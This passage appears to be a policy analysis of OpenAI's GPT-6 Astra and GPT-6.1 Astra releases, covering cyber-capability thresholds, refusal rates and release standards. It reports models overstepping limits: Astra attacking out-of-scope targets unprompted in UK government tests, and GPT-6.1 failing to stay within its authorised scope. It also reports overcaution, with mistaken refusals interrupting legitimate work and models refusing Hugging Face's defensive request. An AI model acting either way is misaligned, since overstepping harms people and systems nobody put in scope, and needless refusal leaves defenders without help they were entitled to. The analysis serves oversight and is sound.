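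OpenAI was already developing GPT-6 Astra, which it says took no part in the attack. On the night of 6 August it concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, and it announced this the next day. Its framework requires safeguards during development at that level, so OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and constant monitoring.

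OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) cites the Hugging Face attack and the evidence about Astra as reasons for stronger monitoring and containment. Forlini reports that OpenAI paused the training of new models for two weeks. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had volunteered its plan to delay Astra.

OpenAI confirmed the Critical level for Astra in *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September. In one test, Astra found two previously unknown flaws and used both in a single attack. OpenAI released the model widely on 3 September, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

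OpenAI released Astra two days after confirming that the model was dangerous. A capability threshold only determines which safeguards a developer needs, so the release decision depended on evidence about the safeguards. In one cyber evaluation, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, a large improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol's 59 per cent, but other safeguards have to catch the remaining 8.5 per cent. OpenAI's framework sets no refusal rate that a model must reach, so this result cannot count as a pass or a fail.

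OpenAI gave Astra's full cyber abilities only to a small group of testers, including the US government and companies that protect important infrastructure. It says it will admit more people once it is confident that the model has "the right calibration" and can help defenders while reducing the potential for misuse. Readers cannot tell from this statement when OpenAI should widen access. The company could set targets in advance for the share of harmful requests that get through and the share of honest defenders' requests that the model refuses.

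The second target matters because mistaken refusals disrupt legitimate work. Fried (2026) reports in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that the safeguards may interrupt tasks unrelated to security. In ChatGPT the user can review the action that caused the interruption, but a task that another company's software runs on Astra stops. Hugging Face had already faced a worse form of this problem while it was dealing with the attack by OpenAI's models. It asked Anthropic's models for help and they refused, so it used a Chinese open-source model instead. One case does not show how common such refusals are, but it supports the warning in the experts' letter that strict limits can hurt defenders more than attackers.

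Refusing criminals' requests also does not stop a model from exceeding its instructions. On 28 September the UK AI Security Institute reported that a pre-release version of Astra, tested with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, attacked out-of-scope targets without being asked to in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3 per cent (The Next Web, *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, 2026).

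### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September, OpenAI shelved the planned October public release of its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Reuters was relaying a Wall Street Journal report, and it is unclear how often the model overstepped or what result would let OpenAI release it.

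OpenAI could release GPT-6 Astra with restrictions partly because a filter can recognise many of the requests OpenAI wants to block. GPT-6.1 Astra may cause harm even when the request is harmless. For example, a user might ask it to tidy a company's files, and it might delete a backup or log in to a system nobody mentioned. A filter for criminal requests would not block this request, and checking customers' identities would not help much, because a trustworthy customer could have the same problem.

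Removing the model's tools would help, since a model that can only write text cannot log in to anything. But the restricted version, like any increment, would have to be useful on its own, and much of such a model's value comes from the work it can do with tools. OpenAI could also make the model ask permission before every important action, which would be safer, but users who approve 50 harmless actions in a morning may stop reading the requests.

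A public standard for releasing GPT-6.1 Astra could be fairly simple. As with Waymo's lane closures, about 3,000 varied tasks in a row without a failure would show with 95 per cent confidence that the model oversteps in no more than one task in 1,000. The tasks would have to be realistic enough that the model did not recognise them as tests. OpenAI would also need a reliable way to detect overstepping, which it lacked in July.
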